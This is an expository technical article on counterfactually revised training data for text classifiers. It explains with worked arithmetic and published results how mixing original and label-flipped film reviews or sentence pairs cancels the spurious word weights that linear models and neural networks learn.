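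The combined data contain twice as many reviews as either set alone, so the extra data could explain some of the improvement. To check this, Kaushik and colleagues also trained on about 3,400 original reviews. The SVM improved from 80.0% to 85.1% on original reviews but reached only 54.3% on revised ones, 33 points below the SVM trained on the combined data. The corresponding gap for Naive Bayes was 43 points.

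Even training on 19,000 original reviews didn't solve the problem. The SVM's accuracy on the revised reviews rose to 60.9%, while that of Naive Bayes fell to 42.8%, clearly worse than guessing. One would expect this if many of the neutral words get their weight from a common cause. The SVM's modest gain could come from weaker chance correlations, or from better weights for rare words of praise and blame. Adding the 1,707 revised reviews to these 19,000 helped the SVM much more than Naive Bayes.

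Wang and Culotta ran the control in the other direction. Instead of adding original reviews, they cut the combined data down to the size of the original set. They used logistic regression and recorded only whether each word was present:

| Training reviews | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Original and revised | 81.8% | 86.9% |
| Original and revised, cut to the size of the original set | 80.7% | 84.8% |

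Replacing about half of the original training reviews with revised ones, while keeping the total number the same, lowered the score on the original test by one point and raised it on the revised test by 23. Together, the two controls make it very unlikely that the amount of data explains the result.

Wang and Culotta's logistic regression, trained on the same original reviews, classified 61.5% of the revised ones correctly, about ten points more than the SVM. The 51% figure is therefore specific to one classifier and one way of scaling the words, and 20 points may be as fair an estimate of the typical loss in accuracy as 29. Wang and Culotta also split the reviews into single sentences, each with the label of its review. Adding the revised sentences to the training data raised accuracy on revised test sentences from 60.5% to 76.2%, while accuracy on original sentences fell only from 71.1%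 to 70.5%.

It is less clear whether training on the combined data lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that it may do so slightly, since classifiers trained on the same number of original reviews often did slightly better on the original test. The SVM did better with only original reviews by 1.4 points, or seven of the 488 test reviews, while Naive Bayes did better with the combined data by 3.7 points, or 18 reviews. On a test of this size, an accuracy of around 85% has a margin of error of about three points in either direction, and the published accuracies have no error bars. The experiment can't establish whether a difference of one or two points is real, but the gains on the revised reviews are ten times as large as the margin.

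The follow-up paper's SVM was about eight percentage points more accurate on original test reviews than the first paper's, though both were trained on the same 1,707 original reviews and did about equally badly on revised ones. A different test set or different settings could explain the difference. In both papers, the SVM did much worse on revised reviews than on original ones.

### Training on what the editors left alone

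Kaushik and colleagues cut the edited passages out of the training reviews but left the test reviews whole. This deletion test gives a rough idea of how much the rest of the text indicates about a review's sentiment.

The text left after this deletion fits either label, because it appears in both the original review and its revised version. A person who read only this text should often have trouble guessing the reviewer's verdict. The SVM still reached 57.8% accuracy on the original test reviews, and Naive Bayes reached 59.1%. With 488 test reviews, random guessing would reach at least 57.8% less than once in a thousand tries.

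Some of the excess over 50% probably comes from opinion words rather than from words like "horror" and "script". When an editor reversed a review by inserting words, the original contained nothing to delete, so opinion words could remain. For example, "fantastic" remains in the Atlantis review (the source of the "supposed to be fantastic" example above), which keeps its original, positive label. The low agreement between editors also suggests that opinion words remained, since each editor left some praise or criticism that the other would have changed. A stricter test would delete everything that either editor changed.

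On the other hand, the classifiers had learned poor weights, or none, for many opinion words in the test reviews, and this could have hidden some of the neutral words' contribution. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much any particular word contributed.

### Traces of the editors

The revised reviews were easier to classify than the originals. When trained on 1,707 reviews of the same kind it was tested on, the SVM classified 91.2% of revised reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% of original ones. One likely reason is that editors had to make the new opinion obvious enough to pass inspection and often used the same few words to do it, while the original reviewers were free to be ambivalent.

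Classifiers can also distinguish original reviews from revised ones to some extent. When Kaushik and colleagues trained them to do this, the SVM was right 67.4% of the time and Naive Bayes 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had worried that a classifier trained on the combined data might recognise revised reviews and apply different rules to them, for example by counting "horror" as negative in an original review and as positive in a revised one.

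A linear classifier can't do that, because it has only one weight for "horror". The worry therefore applies mainly to neural networks, which can combine words.

For linear classifiers, a more realistic concern is that the same pool of Mechanical Turk workers revised both the training and test reviews. If those workers often wrote "amazing", a classifier could learn this from the training reviews and score higher on the test. Some of the SVM's 87.3% on revised reviews may therefore reflect their habits and not a better ability to classify sentiment in general. The second set of revisions, described in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, allows a partial check because different people edited the same test reviews. A classifier that had mostly learned the first group's habits should do noticeably worse on the second group's edits.

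That check would still use reviews from IMDb. All the accuracies above also come from IMDb reviews, none longer than about 330 words. It is harder for a classifier to pass the out-of-domain tests by relying on the habits of the original reviewers or the editors, because those habits should help little there.

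## Why does mixing original and revised reviews cancel the weights?

Suppose that 100 original reviews contain "horror", 30 of them positive and 70 negative. (These counts are invented.) If the whole set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the word's Naive Bayes weight is roughly its log-odds, the logarithm of its positive count divided by its negative count:

$$\ln\frac{30}{70} = -0.85$$

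Editors then reverse the opinion in each of these reviews. As Kaushik and colleagues point out in their theoretical follow-up, each revised review keeps the word "horror" but gets the opposite label. The 70 negative reviews become positive and the 30 positive ones become negative, so the log-odds in the revised set are

$$\ln\frac{70}{30} = +0.85$$

A classifier trained only on revised reviews therefore has the same bias in reverse. When the two sets are combined, "horror" appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so its log-odds are zero.

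A word's weight cancels regardless of why the word was more common in one class of original reviews. A word that appears by chance in 18 positive and 32 negative originals also appears in 32 positive and 18 negative revisions, for a total of 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

Opinion words keep their weight because editors add or delete them to flip a review's sentiment. Suppose "awful" appears in 10 positive and 90 negative originals. Editors delete it from 80 of those negative reviews and add it to 40 positive ones that didn't have it. With the labels flipped, the revised set has "awful" in 10 positive and 50 negative reviews.

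| Word | Originals (positive/negative) | Revisions (positive/negative) | Log-odds, originals | Log-odds, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horror | 30/70 | 70/30 | −0.85 | 0 |
| awful | 10/90 | 10/50 | −2.20 | −1.95 |
| uneven, if editors never touch it | 30/70 | 70/30 | −0.85 | 0 |
| uneven, if editors delete it from half of the negative reviews | 30/70 | 35/30 | −0.85 | −0.43 |

The third row shows a drawback of the method. "Uneven" is a mild criticism, but if editors always leave it unchanged, it has the same counts as "horror" and loses all its weight. Joshi and He (2021) give an example from sentence pairs in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. An editor makes a sentence contradict its partner by changing "eating" to "drinking". A Naive Bayes model trained on only the original and edited versions gives zero weight to every word except "eating"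 and "drinking". "Two" therefore gets no weight, even though changing "two children" to "three children" would also have produced a contradiction.

Joshi and He prove in a linear model that genuine features become indistinguishable from spurious ones when editors leave them unchanged. If the edits cover too little of the genuine signal, the combined data can produce a worse classifier than the original data alone. This is probably less of a problem for film reviews, because two editors of the same review often changed different passages. When one editor overlooks a criticism, another will often change it, so an opinion word is more likely to lose part of its weight, as in the last row, than all of it.

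### When the classifier fits all the words together

The counting argument is nearly exact for Naive Bayes. Logistic regression and SVMs fit all the weights together, so a word can have zero correlation with the label and still get a nonzero weight. The derivation below, which is not a published result, applies the least-squares formula for two features to pairs of reviews. Kaushik and colleagues use the same formula for their Gaussian model.

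Let $x_1$ be a review's opinion score, the number of words of praise minus the number of words of blame. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the review contains "horror" and 0 if it doesn't, and let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. With $V$ for variances and $C$ for covariances, the weight of "horror" is

$$w_2 = \frac{V_1 C_{2y} - C_{12} C_{1y}}{V_1 V_2 - C_{12}^2}$$

In the combined data, both versions of a review have the same $x_2$, while $y$ is +1 in one and −1 in the other. The products of $x_2$ and $y$ cancel within every pair, so $C_{2y}$ is zero, but the second term of the numerator remains. Dividing by the matching formula for the opinion score's weight, $w_1 = V_2C_{1y}/(V_1V_2 - C_{12}^2)$, gives

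$$w_2 = -w_1 \frac{C_{12}}{V_2} = -w_1 D$$

where $D$ is the average opinion score of reviews with "horror" minus the average for reviews without it. Since every pair contributes both of its versions, $D$ compares the average sentiment vocabulary of horror pairs with that of other pairs. "Horror" gets a weight of zero only if the two averages are equal (or if the opinion score itself is useless).

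They will differ if editors leave negative words behind. Most horror reviews start out negative, so leftover negative words are more common in horror pairs than leftover positive ones. $D$ is then negative, and "horror" gets a *positive* weight. This weight offsets leftover negative words that don't indicate the label, much as the weight on "Gatsby" canceled the "great" in a film's title.

To see how large this effect might be, suppose that half of all reviews contain "horror", and that 30% of those are positive, compared with 70% of the rest. Also suppose that the opinion score averages +1 in positive originals and −1 in negative ones, with a variance of 1 around each average.

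| Training data | Average score of revised reviews | Weight of opinion score | Weight of "horror" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | – | 0.46 | −0.43 |
| Revisions only | ±1 | 0.46 | +0.43 |
| Both | ±1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both, edits stop short | ±0.5 | 0.46 | +0.09 |
| Both, edits overshoot | ±1.5 | 0.48 | −0.10 |

In the fourth row, a negative review goes from −1 to +0.5, so the pair averages −0.25. A positive review goes from +1 to −0.5, so that pair averages +0.25. Because 70% of horror pairs start out negative, they average −0.1, while the others average +0.1. So $D$ is −0.2, and the weight of "horror" is 0.46 × 0.2, or 0.09.

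It isn't clear which of the last two rows is closer to the film-review experiment. Phrases such as "supposed to be fantastic" leave old praise in the revised reviews, but these reviews were easier for an SVM to classify than the originals, which suggests that editors often made the new opinion stronger than the old one. In either row, about a fifth of the original weight remains.

Similarly, when logistic regression is trained, the weight of "horror" stops changing only when the errors in reviews that contain the word add up to zero. Suppose the classifier gives the positive version of a horror review a 0.7 probability of being positive and the negative version a 0.1 probability. The errors are 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so this pair pushes the weight up. The two errors cancel only if the probabilities add up to one, that is, if the two versions have equal and opposite scores.

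The closest published result is Joshi and He's. They also train a linear model on originals and edits by least squares, and the spurious features get a weight of exactly zero. But they assume that each edit shifts the genuine features exactly to the average of the opposite label, which corresponds to the third row of the table.

### Missing words and unequal mixtures

Editors don't always keep neutral words. If they drop "horror" from a fifth of the revisions, whatever the label, the revised set has it in 56 positive and 24 negative reviews. The combined counts are 86 and 94, and the log-odds are

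$$\ln\frac{86}{94} = -0.09$$

so nearly nine tenths of the original weight is still gone. If editors drop the word only when making a review positive, perhaps because "thriller" sounds more flattering, the counts are 86 and 100 and the log-odds are −0.15. For half of the original weight to survive, they would have to drop "horror" from more than two thirds of all revisions.

Having too few revisions does more damage. With $m$ originals for every revision, a word whose positive share in the originals is $p$ has log-odds of

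$$\ln\frac{mp + (1-p)}{m(1-p) + p}$$

For "horror", with a share of 0.3, this gives:

| Originals per revision | Log-odds of "horror" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.55 |
| 11 | −0.69 |
| No revisions | −0.85 |

The film-review experiment included a mixture close to the fourth row. Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 revised reviews to about 19,000 originals, a ratio of roughly 11 to 1, and compared the result with the equal mixture:

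| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | Naive Bayes, original test | Naive Bayes, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 85.2% | 48.4% |
| 1,707 original and 1,707 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 91.2% |

Naive Bayes trained on 1,707 original reviews and 1,707 revisions classifies 91.2% of revised test reviews correctly. With 19,000 originals and the same revisions, it classifies only 48.4% correctly. The counting argument may explain the drop. With about 11 originals for every revision, "horror" keeps about four fifths of its weight, and so does every other neutral word with a similar skew toward one label.

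The SVM gained 15 points from the same revisions, perhaps because some reviews affect its weights more than others. Originals that lie far on the correct side of the boundary aren't support vectors, so they don't affect the weights. Revised reviews that the SVM would otherwise misclassify become support vectors, so they probably have more influence than their one-in-twelve share of the data suggests. Kaushik and colleagues don't test either explanation. Both classifiers also learn some new opinion words from the revisions, but that alone wouldn't explain why Naive Bayes does so much better with fewer originals.

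On this evidence, the extra 17,000 originals don't help Naive Bayes, which does at least as well on both tests with the equal mixture. With the extra originals, the SVM gains four points on original reviews but loses eleven on revised ones. One remedy is to count each revision eleven times. By the arithmetic above, this would bring the weight of "horror" back to zero, provided that the revised reviews are a representative sample. It would work less well for rare words, because a word found in 50 of the 19,000 originals will appear in only four or five of the revisions, too few to reliably offset its imbalance between positive and negative reviews.

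### Revision as an intervention

Kaushik and colleagues argue that revising reviews resembles an intervention, which in causal research means setting a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. In the earlier invented example, a film's budget influences both its genre and its reviews, which is how "horror" becomes linked to the negative label. Once every review has a version with each label, the budget no longer predicts the label. It still affects how often "horror" appears, but that no longer helps a classifier predict the label.

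This interpretation holds whether the text determines the label or the reviewer's sentiment produces the text. In the first case, the editors intervene on the passages that express the opinion. In the second, the researchers intervene on the sentiment, and the editor writes the review that the same person would have written after reaching the opposite verdict. In both cases, Kaushik and colleagues expect a model to rely only on the genuine feature. In their Gaussian model, this holds even if the classifier measures that feature with noise. Before the intervention, such noise was enough to give the neutral feature a weight.

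A real intervention would assign labels without regard to the film. Revised reviews alone don't do this, because their labels are always the reverse of the originals' and so still depend on the budget. The revised review of a low-budget film is usually positive. Including both versions of every review removes the dependence exactly. Deciding by coin toss whether to revise each review would remove it on average, without adding any reviews. Wang and Culotta's mixture of originals and revisions, cut to the size of the original set, was similar to the coin-toss version and gave nearly the same benefit as the full mixture.

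*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu et al., 2023) proves a version of the claim for images. In its model, the shape of a handwritten digit determines its label, and hidden causes link the shape to other features such as colour. Setting the shape independently removes that link, even if the colour stays the same. Likewise, editors don't need to change the word "horror", or even know that it is a problem.

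Their experiments also show that the quality of the new examples matters. In one training set, digit and colour had a correlation of 0.95, and a standard classifier correctly labelled 69.8% of test images in which the two were unrelated. Adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with the shape set independently raised accuracy to 80.3%. The same intervention with a different type of generator lowered it to 61.3%. CutMix, a common technique that pastes patches of one image into another, lowered it to 43.7%. Reddy and colleagues point out that each patch keeps its combination of shape and colour, so pasting doesn't remove the correlation.

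Deleting words at random from reviews would fail for a similar reason. If random deletion removes "horror" from a fifth of the original reviews that contain it, regardless of their label, the counts fall from 30 and 70 to 24 and 56, and the log-odds are still −0.85.

Changing the neutral attribute while keeping the label can also break the link between them. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) study medical notes in which a caregiver's writing style is linked to the diagnosis, because certain patients see certain caregivers. Ideally, the training data would contain every note as each caregiver would have written it. They show that the best classifier for such data has the same accuracy however the link between caregiver and diagnosis later changes, and that no other classifier has higher worst-case accuracy. This result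 depends on the rewritten notes being accurate. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, a careless imitation of that person's style might add false blood pressure readings to other patients' notes.

For films, this would mean rewriting every review as if it were about a horror film while keeping its verdict. If half of all reviews are positive, half of the resulting horror reviews are too. This approach doesn't affect the weight of "uneven", but it only works on attributes that someone has thought of. Reversing the sentiment cancels the weight of every word that editors leave unchanged, including "my", "has" and others that nobody would have suspected.

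### Reversing the label half the time

Gardner and colleagues reach a related conclusion without using causal language. They imagine a person who repeatedly draws a text from a biased dataset, edits it, labels the result and puts it into a new dataset. Two probabilities describe this procedure for each word:

- The edit sensitivity $s$ is the probability that the label changed, given that the word is in the edited text.
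- The edit probability $e$ is the probability that the word is new, given that it is in the edited text.

Let $r$ again be the probability that the person who built the original dataset rejected a text with the word because it had the wrong label. The share of the favoured label among edited texts with the word is then

$$\frac{1 - r\left(s - es + \frac{e}{2}\right)}{2 - r}$$

By Proposition 1, this equals one half in exactly three cases: when $r$ = 0, when $e$ = 1, or when $s$ = 1/2. The first means the data had no bias to begin with. The second requires editors to have inserted the word in every edited text that contains it, which isn't practical. That leaves the third case, which means reversing the label half the time for each word.

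Editors keep "horror", so its $e$ is about zero and the formula reduces to $(1 - rs)/(2 - r)$. The favoured label is negative, and a negative share of 0.7 corresponds to an $r$ of 0.57. The negative share after editing is then $0.7 - 0.4s$:

| Edit sensitivity | Negative share of "horror" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.85 |
| 0.43 | 0.53 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.85 |

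Gardner and colleagues compared two real sets of edited texts with their originals. In BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity of the words was 0.43, close to the ideal. Many words in the original questions appeared more often with one answer, while almost none in the edited questions had a detectable imbalance. The other set was the second group of revisions of IMDb test reviews, from the contrast-set paper. Every edit reversed the label, so the sensitivity was 1 for every word, and a plot of the words' shares looked much the same for the edited reviews as for the originals.

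This fits the poor results of classifiers trained only on revised reviews. The formula predicts that a neutral word will correlate as strongly with a label in the revised reviews as in the originals, but with the opposite label, so a plot of all the words together would hardly change. However, the plots were compared by eye, and in a set of under 500 reviews, few words are common enough for the test to detect anything but a strong correlation.

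Gardner and colleagues plot the originals and the edits separately and don't analyse them as one dataset. But their formula also covers the combined data if we treat an untouched original as an edit that changed nothing. Half of the reviews with "horror" then have a reversed label and half don't, so $s$ = 1/2 and the bias disappears. An edit sensitivity of 1 is therefore a problem if the edits are used alone, but it is the right value if they will be mixed with an equal number of originals.

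The proposition assumes that the presence of each word, the chance of editing it and the chance of reversing the label are independent. Gardner and colleagues say that human edits can't realistically meet these conditions, and they present the result as guidance for monitoring data collection. Edits to film reviews violate the conditions badly, because editors insert "great" to reverse the label. The $z$ scores in *CORE* show that "great" is still strongly tied to the positive label in the combined data, although half of the reviews have a reversed label.

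This failure helps when classifying reviews, because a classifier that gave "great" no weight would be of little use. Mixing therefore removes correlations that are spurious in the causal sense but leaves many that violate the competency assumption.

### New correlations from the editors

Editors can also create correlations that the original reviews didn't have. Suppose "would" appears in 50 positive and 50 negative originals. Editors delete it from 10 of the negative reviews and add it to 10 positive reviews that didn't have it. It then appears in 40 positive and 60 negative revisions, and the combined log-odds are

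$$\ln\frac{90}{110} = -0.20$$

The lists of frequent edits in Kaushik and colleagues' original paper suggest that something like this happened. "Would" is among the ten words that editors most often removed when making reviews positive and among the ten they most often inserted when making reviews negative, though they also often removed it when making reviews negative. "Many" and "watch" are among the ten words editors most often inserted when making reviews positive, and they appear in none of the other lists. Perhaps editors wrote phrases such as "worth a watch". The lists give no counts, so these words may have gained a lot of weight or almost none.

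The evidence of the problem is stronger in sentence pairs. Joshi and He report that the revisions collected by Kaushik and colleagues made two known biases worse. Models that classify these pairs tend to take shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, and negation as a sign of contradiction. The edits fit the second bias, since "no" was among the ten words editors most often inserted to turn a sentence that followed from its partner into one that contradicted it. Editors can nearly always create a contradiction by adding "no", but they have no equally simple way to revise a film review.

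Editors can also make the subtler mistake of all imagining the same situation. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) analyses edits in which the writer guesses the most likely context for a text, and finds that a model trained on them may still depend on spurious features. For example, if editors always picture a good horror film as campy fun, the revised horror reviews will contain only one kind of praise. The paper recommends giving editors a range of plausible contexts to consider.

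Gardner and colleagues expect large edited training sets to contain some artefacts of this kind. They recommend checking word statistics during collection, and perhaps using different procedures for the training and test data, so that a classifier can't score well by learning one group's habits.

### Recognising revised reviews

The weights cancel only if "horror" has the same weight in all reviews. A neural network that recognised revised reviews could treat the word differently in them, and so do well on both kinds of test review while relying on neutral words as much as before.

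When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell the two kinds of review apart, it was right 77.3% of the time, about eight points more than the better of the two linear classifiers. Suppose that its mistakes are equally common in both kinds of review and have nothing to do with the label. Among the horror reviews that it takes for originals, 77.3% really are originals, with a positive share of 0.3, and the rest are revisions, with a share of 0.7. The overall share is

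$$0.773 \times 0.3 + 0.227 \times 0.7 = 0.39$$

which corresponds to log-odds of −0.44. A model with this ability could thus recover about half of the association that mixing was supposed to remove.

The test shows that revised reviews can be recognised, but not that a sentiment classifier uses the difference. Learning opposite rules for "horror" in original and revised reviews is harder than learning one rule for "great" that works in both. Revised sentence pairs were much harder to recognise, perhaps because an editor has less room to leave traces in a single sentence. Always giving the more common answer was right 66.7% of the time, and no model beat that by more than three points.

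## Do neural networks and language models learn the same associations?

A linear classifier has one weight for "horror" and applies it in every review. A neural network combines the words in a review over several layers, so the effect of "horror" on the score depends on the other words and can't be described by a single number.

A tiny invented network shows why. Let $g$, $b$ and $n$ be 1 if a phrase contains "good", "bad" and "not" respectively, and 0 otherwise. The score is

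$$z = g - b - 2\max(0,\,n+g-1) + 2\max(0,\,n+b-1)$$

Each of the last two terms is zero unless both of its words are present. Adding "not" to "good" lowers the score from 1 to −1, adding it to "bad" raises the score from −1 to 1, and "not" by itself scores zero. The network correctly labels "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", which no linear classifier on a bag of words can do for all four phrases. The effect of "not" is −2, +2 or 0 depending on the other words in the phrase, so it has no single weight in this network. A larger network could similarly learn to count "horror" against a film only in short reviews, or only next to "teenage".

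Researchers have to measure something else instead, and the simplest option is accuracy on revised reviews, which falls if the network relies on text the editors left unchanged. This measure covers all neutral words at once, so it doesn't show which ones the network relies on. For a more targeted test, researchers can remove one word or pattern from a text and record how much the predicted probability changes, though an edit rarely changes only one thing. They can also compare a word's embedding, the long list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with those of other words. Similar embeddings suggest that the network treats two words alike, but they don't show how much either word affects the label of a full review.

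### The networks in the 2020 experiment

Kaushik and colleagues ran their film-review experiment on three neural networks as well as on the linear classifiers. The first, a Bi-LSTM, processes a review word by word in both directions while updating a running summary. Its word embeddings started out random, so it learned only from the training reviews. The second, based on ELMo, started from word representations that an earlier model had learned from a large amount of other text. The third, BERT, had also been pretrained on such text, and the researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the labelled reviews.

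| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, revised test | ELMo, original test | ELMo, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 81.9% | 66.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 63.8% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together | 81.5% | 92.0% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 82.4% | 61.1% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
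| About 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 86.5% | 64.3% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 88.7% | 79.5% | 88.3% | 84.6% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The Bi-LSTM behaved much like the SVM. Its accuracy was 23.6 points lower on revised reviews than on original ones, and training on the combined data raised its accuracy on revised reviews from 55.7% to 92.0%. So a network that can represent "not good" correctly can still depend heavily on neutral words. BERT's accuracy dropped only 5.2 points between original and revised reviews.

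After training on the original reviews, the Bi-LSTM got both reviews in a pair right more often than it got both wrong, by a margin of 35 percentage points. The margin was 49 points for ELMo and 70 for BERT. BERT did about as well without training on any revised reviews as the SVM did after training on the combined data (71 points). Training on the combined data raised the networks' margins to 74, 77 and 84 points, so the revised reviews helped the weaker networks most.

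BERT's small drop probably understates its reliance on neutral words. The revised reviews seem to be easier than the originals, so a classifier that ignored neutral words should score higher on them. BERT trained on the combined data scored 6.6 points higher on the revised reviews than on the originals, while BERT trained only on the originals scored 5.2 points lower. These results differ by almost 12 points, although some of the difference must come from learning the editors' favourite words.

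The amount of data doesn't explain the gains. When trained on about 3,400 original reviews, BERT reached 86.1% on revised reviews, nine points lower than with the combined data. It scored 1.7 points higher on original reviews, a difference of about eight reviews out of 488. Adding the 1,707 revised reviews to 19,000 originals raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews from 88.3% to 93.9% without changing its 93.2% accuracy on originals.

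### Did the association really disappear?

A network that classifies both original and revised reviews accurately might still be using the word "horror", by detecting which reviews were revised and applying the opposite rule to them.

The other half of the experiment, which used sentence pairs with three possible labels, offers a cleaner check. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on only the second sentences from 500,000 pairs. The task can't be solved properly without the first sentence, yet the network was right 69.0% of the time because it used patterns in how people wrote the second sentences. Always giving the most common label would have been right 34.7% of the time.

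In one set of revisions, editors changed only the first sentence of each pair, so the same second sentence appears with all three labels across the original pair and its two revisions. A network given only the second sentence can't distinguish the revised pairs from the original because its input is identical for all three. On the revised pairs, the network trained on 500,000 original pairs was right only 15.4% of the time, far below the 33% expected from random guessing.

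Trained on about 8,300 original pairs, the network reached 60.2% accuracy on original test pairs. Replacing most of those training pairs with revised ones lowered its accuracy to 44.0%, and training on revised pairs alone lowered it to 32.4%, no better than always giving the most common answer. The cancellation therefore works in a neural network as the counting argument predicts, at least when the network can't tell original pairs from revised ones. The network trained on the mixture still scored nine points above always giving the most common answer, which suggests that mixing original and revised pairs doesn't remove every association.

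Kaushik and colleagues also ran their deletion test on the networks, training them on film reviews without the edited passages. The Bi-LSTM reached 60.2%, slightly higher than the linear classifiers. BERT reached 49.2%, which is indistinguishable from random guessing because the standard error with 488 test reviews is 2.3 points, although they describe it as worse than guessing.

BERT may still rely on neutral words, even though it scored at chance on the deletion test. ELMo scored 50.3% on the same test but lost 15 points when it moved from original to revised reviews, so a model can apparently rely considerably on neutral words and still score at chance after training on the remaining text. The signal in that text may have been too weak for BERT and ELMo to learn from, in which case they would give nearly every review the same label and be right about half the time. The gaps may also have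 made the training texts too different from the whole reviews in the test.

### Does pretraining protect a network?

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT lost less accuracy because it was pretrained on a larger dataset in which the spurious patterns may not have held. Pretraining uses no sentiment labels, but by learning to predict words from their context, the model also learns a good deal about which words are similar and how negation works.

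The linear model in their follow-up paper suggests a related explanation. In that model, a neutral feature gets weight when the real feature is measured imprecisely. A Bi-LSTM has to learn the meaning of "tedious" from a handful of reviews, while BERT starts with a decent representation of it, so neutral words would add less to BERT's predictions.

However, the comparison between the networks doesn't isolate pretraining, because BERT and the Bi-LSTM also differ in size and design. ELMo also had pretrained word representations, and its drop of 15 points was between BERT's and the Bi-LSTM's. Training on more original reviews didn't help ELMo either, as its accuracy on revised reviews fell from 66.7% with 1,707 originals to 64.3% with 19,000.

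BERT also did badly on the sentence pairs. After fine-tuning on 1,670 original pairs, it was right on 72.2% of original test pairs and 39.7% of pairs with a revised first sentence. Fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs raised these accuracies to 90.4% and 54.3%. Adding revised pairs to the small training set raised accuracy on pairs with a revised first sentence from 39.7% to 64.6%. Pretraining therefore didn't protect BERT in general. It may help more with sentiment because a word like "dreadful" expresses an opinion in almost any task, while no word in either sentence of a pair clearly shows how the two are related.

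Later results on other tasks are also mixed. Ravuru and Srivastava compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining. On sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine of the ten surface patterns they tested, and RoBERTa on six. On online comments, both relied on all ten patterns, most of which were mentions of religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group of comments was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining overcomes the word-overlap shortcut but doesn't separate mentions of identity from toxicity. That seems plausible, since insults aimed at particular groups are also common in ordinary text.

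### How fine-tuning moves a word

A pretrained model can start with a sensible representation of a word and lose it during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an invented training set in which "performances" appears only in praise, such as "stunning performances". A classifier that learns to treat the word itself as praise will label "lackluster performances" as positive.

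Their real experiments compare a word's neighbours before and after fine-tuning. They feed RoBERTa the word by itself, between the markers for the start and end of a text, and average the outputs of its last layer. They do the same for all 50,265 entries in its vocabulary. The similarity between two of the resulting lists of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, is the cosine of the angle between them:

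$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}|}$$

The nearest neighbours of a word are the entries with the highest cosine.

Researchers created two correlations in Amazon product reviews by discarding every negative review that contained "book" and every positive one that contained "movie". They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest. They added no correlations to SST-2, the collection of film-review sentences in the last row of the table, but about 92% of its texts with "spielberg" are positive.

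| Word | Some neighbours before fine-tuning | Some neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie (planted, negative) | film, music, picture, production | baffled, flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| book (planted, positive) | store, material, fuel, library | perfect, amazingly, remarkable, benefited |
| spielberg (natural, positive) | spiegel, rosenberg, goldberg, zimmerman | exquisite, dedicated, important, remarkable |

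Before fine-tuning, "movie" was close to "film", and "spielberg" was close to similar-looking surnames. Afterwards, the words closest to each expressed praise or blame. Chew and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same shift when the planted link held in only 80% or 90% of cases.

They argue that this misplacement is how neutral words acquire their influence. The evidence is less direct than it looks, because the classifier treats a word fed in by itself as a one-word review. If it labels the review "movie" negative, its last layer will tend to place that review near other one-word reviews with the same label, such as "disappointing". The neighbours may therefore reflect the learned association without explaining how it arose. They are still useful evidence that the association exists, and they are easier to read than millions of parameters.

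To turn the comparison into a number, Chew and colleagues take the 100 nearest neighbours of a word before and after fine-tuning. A reference classifier $f^*$ gives each neighbour a probability of being positive. The word's spurious score is the average change,

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|f^*(\text{old neighbour } i) - f^*(\text{new neighbour } i)\right|$$

"Awful" should score low because its neighbours are negative words before and after fine-tuning. With scores multiplied by 100, "movie" scored 67.4 in the planted data, while "film", which had no planted link, scored 0.03. After fine-tuning on an unfiltered sample, "movie" scored 0.09.

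In this test, the reference classifier was trained on the unfiltered sample. Someone looking for unknown spurious words won't have such a classifier, so for natural correlations Chew and colleagues used the suspect classifier itself as the reference. They listed the highest-scoring words, and three annotators voted on whether each was spurious. On SST-2, six of the top ten words and about half of the top fifty were judged spurious. For an earlier method that needs several datasets, the figures were four of the top ten and about a third of the top fifty.

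These figures are hard to interpret because most words in any vocabulary are neutral, so a random list might also do well. The annotators could judge only whether a word is relevant to sentiment, not whether the classifier misuses it. Some of the confirmed words are questionable too. The SST-2 list includes "allow" and "default" but also "not" and "problem", and the Amazon list includes "flashy", "average" and "empty", which can all be criticisms of a product.

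### Holding a network to its pretrained meanings

If fine-tuning spoils the representation of "movie", limiting how much fine-tuning can change it should help. Chew and colleagues call this approach NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language", and test four versions of it.

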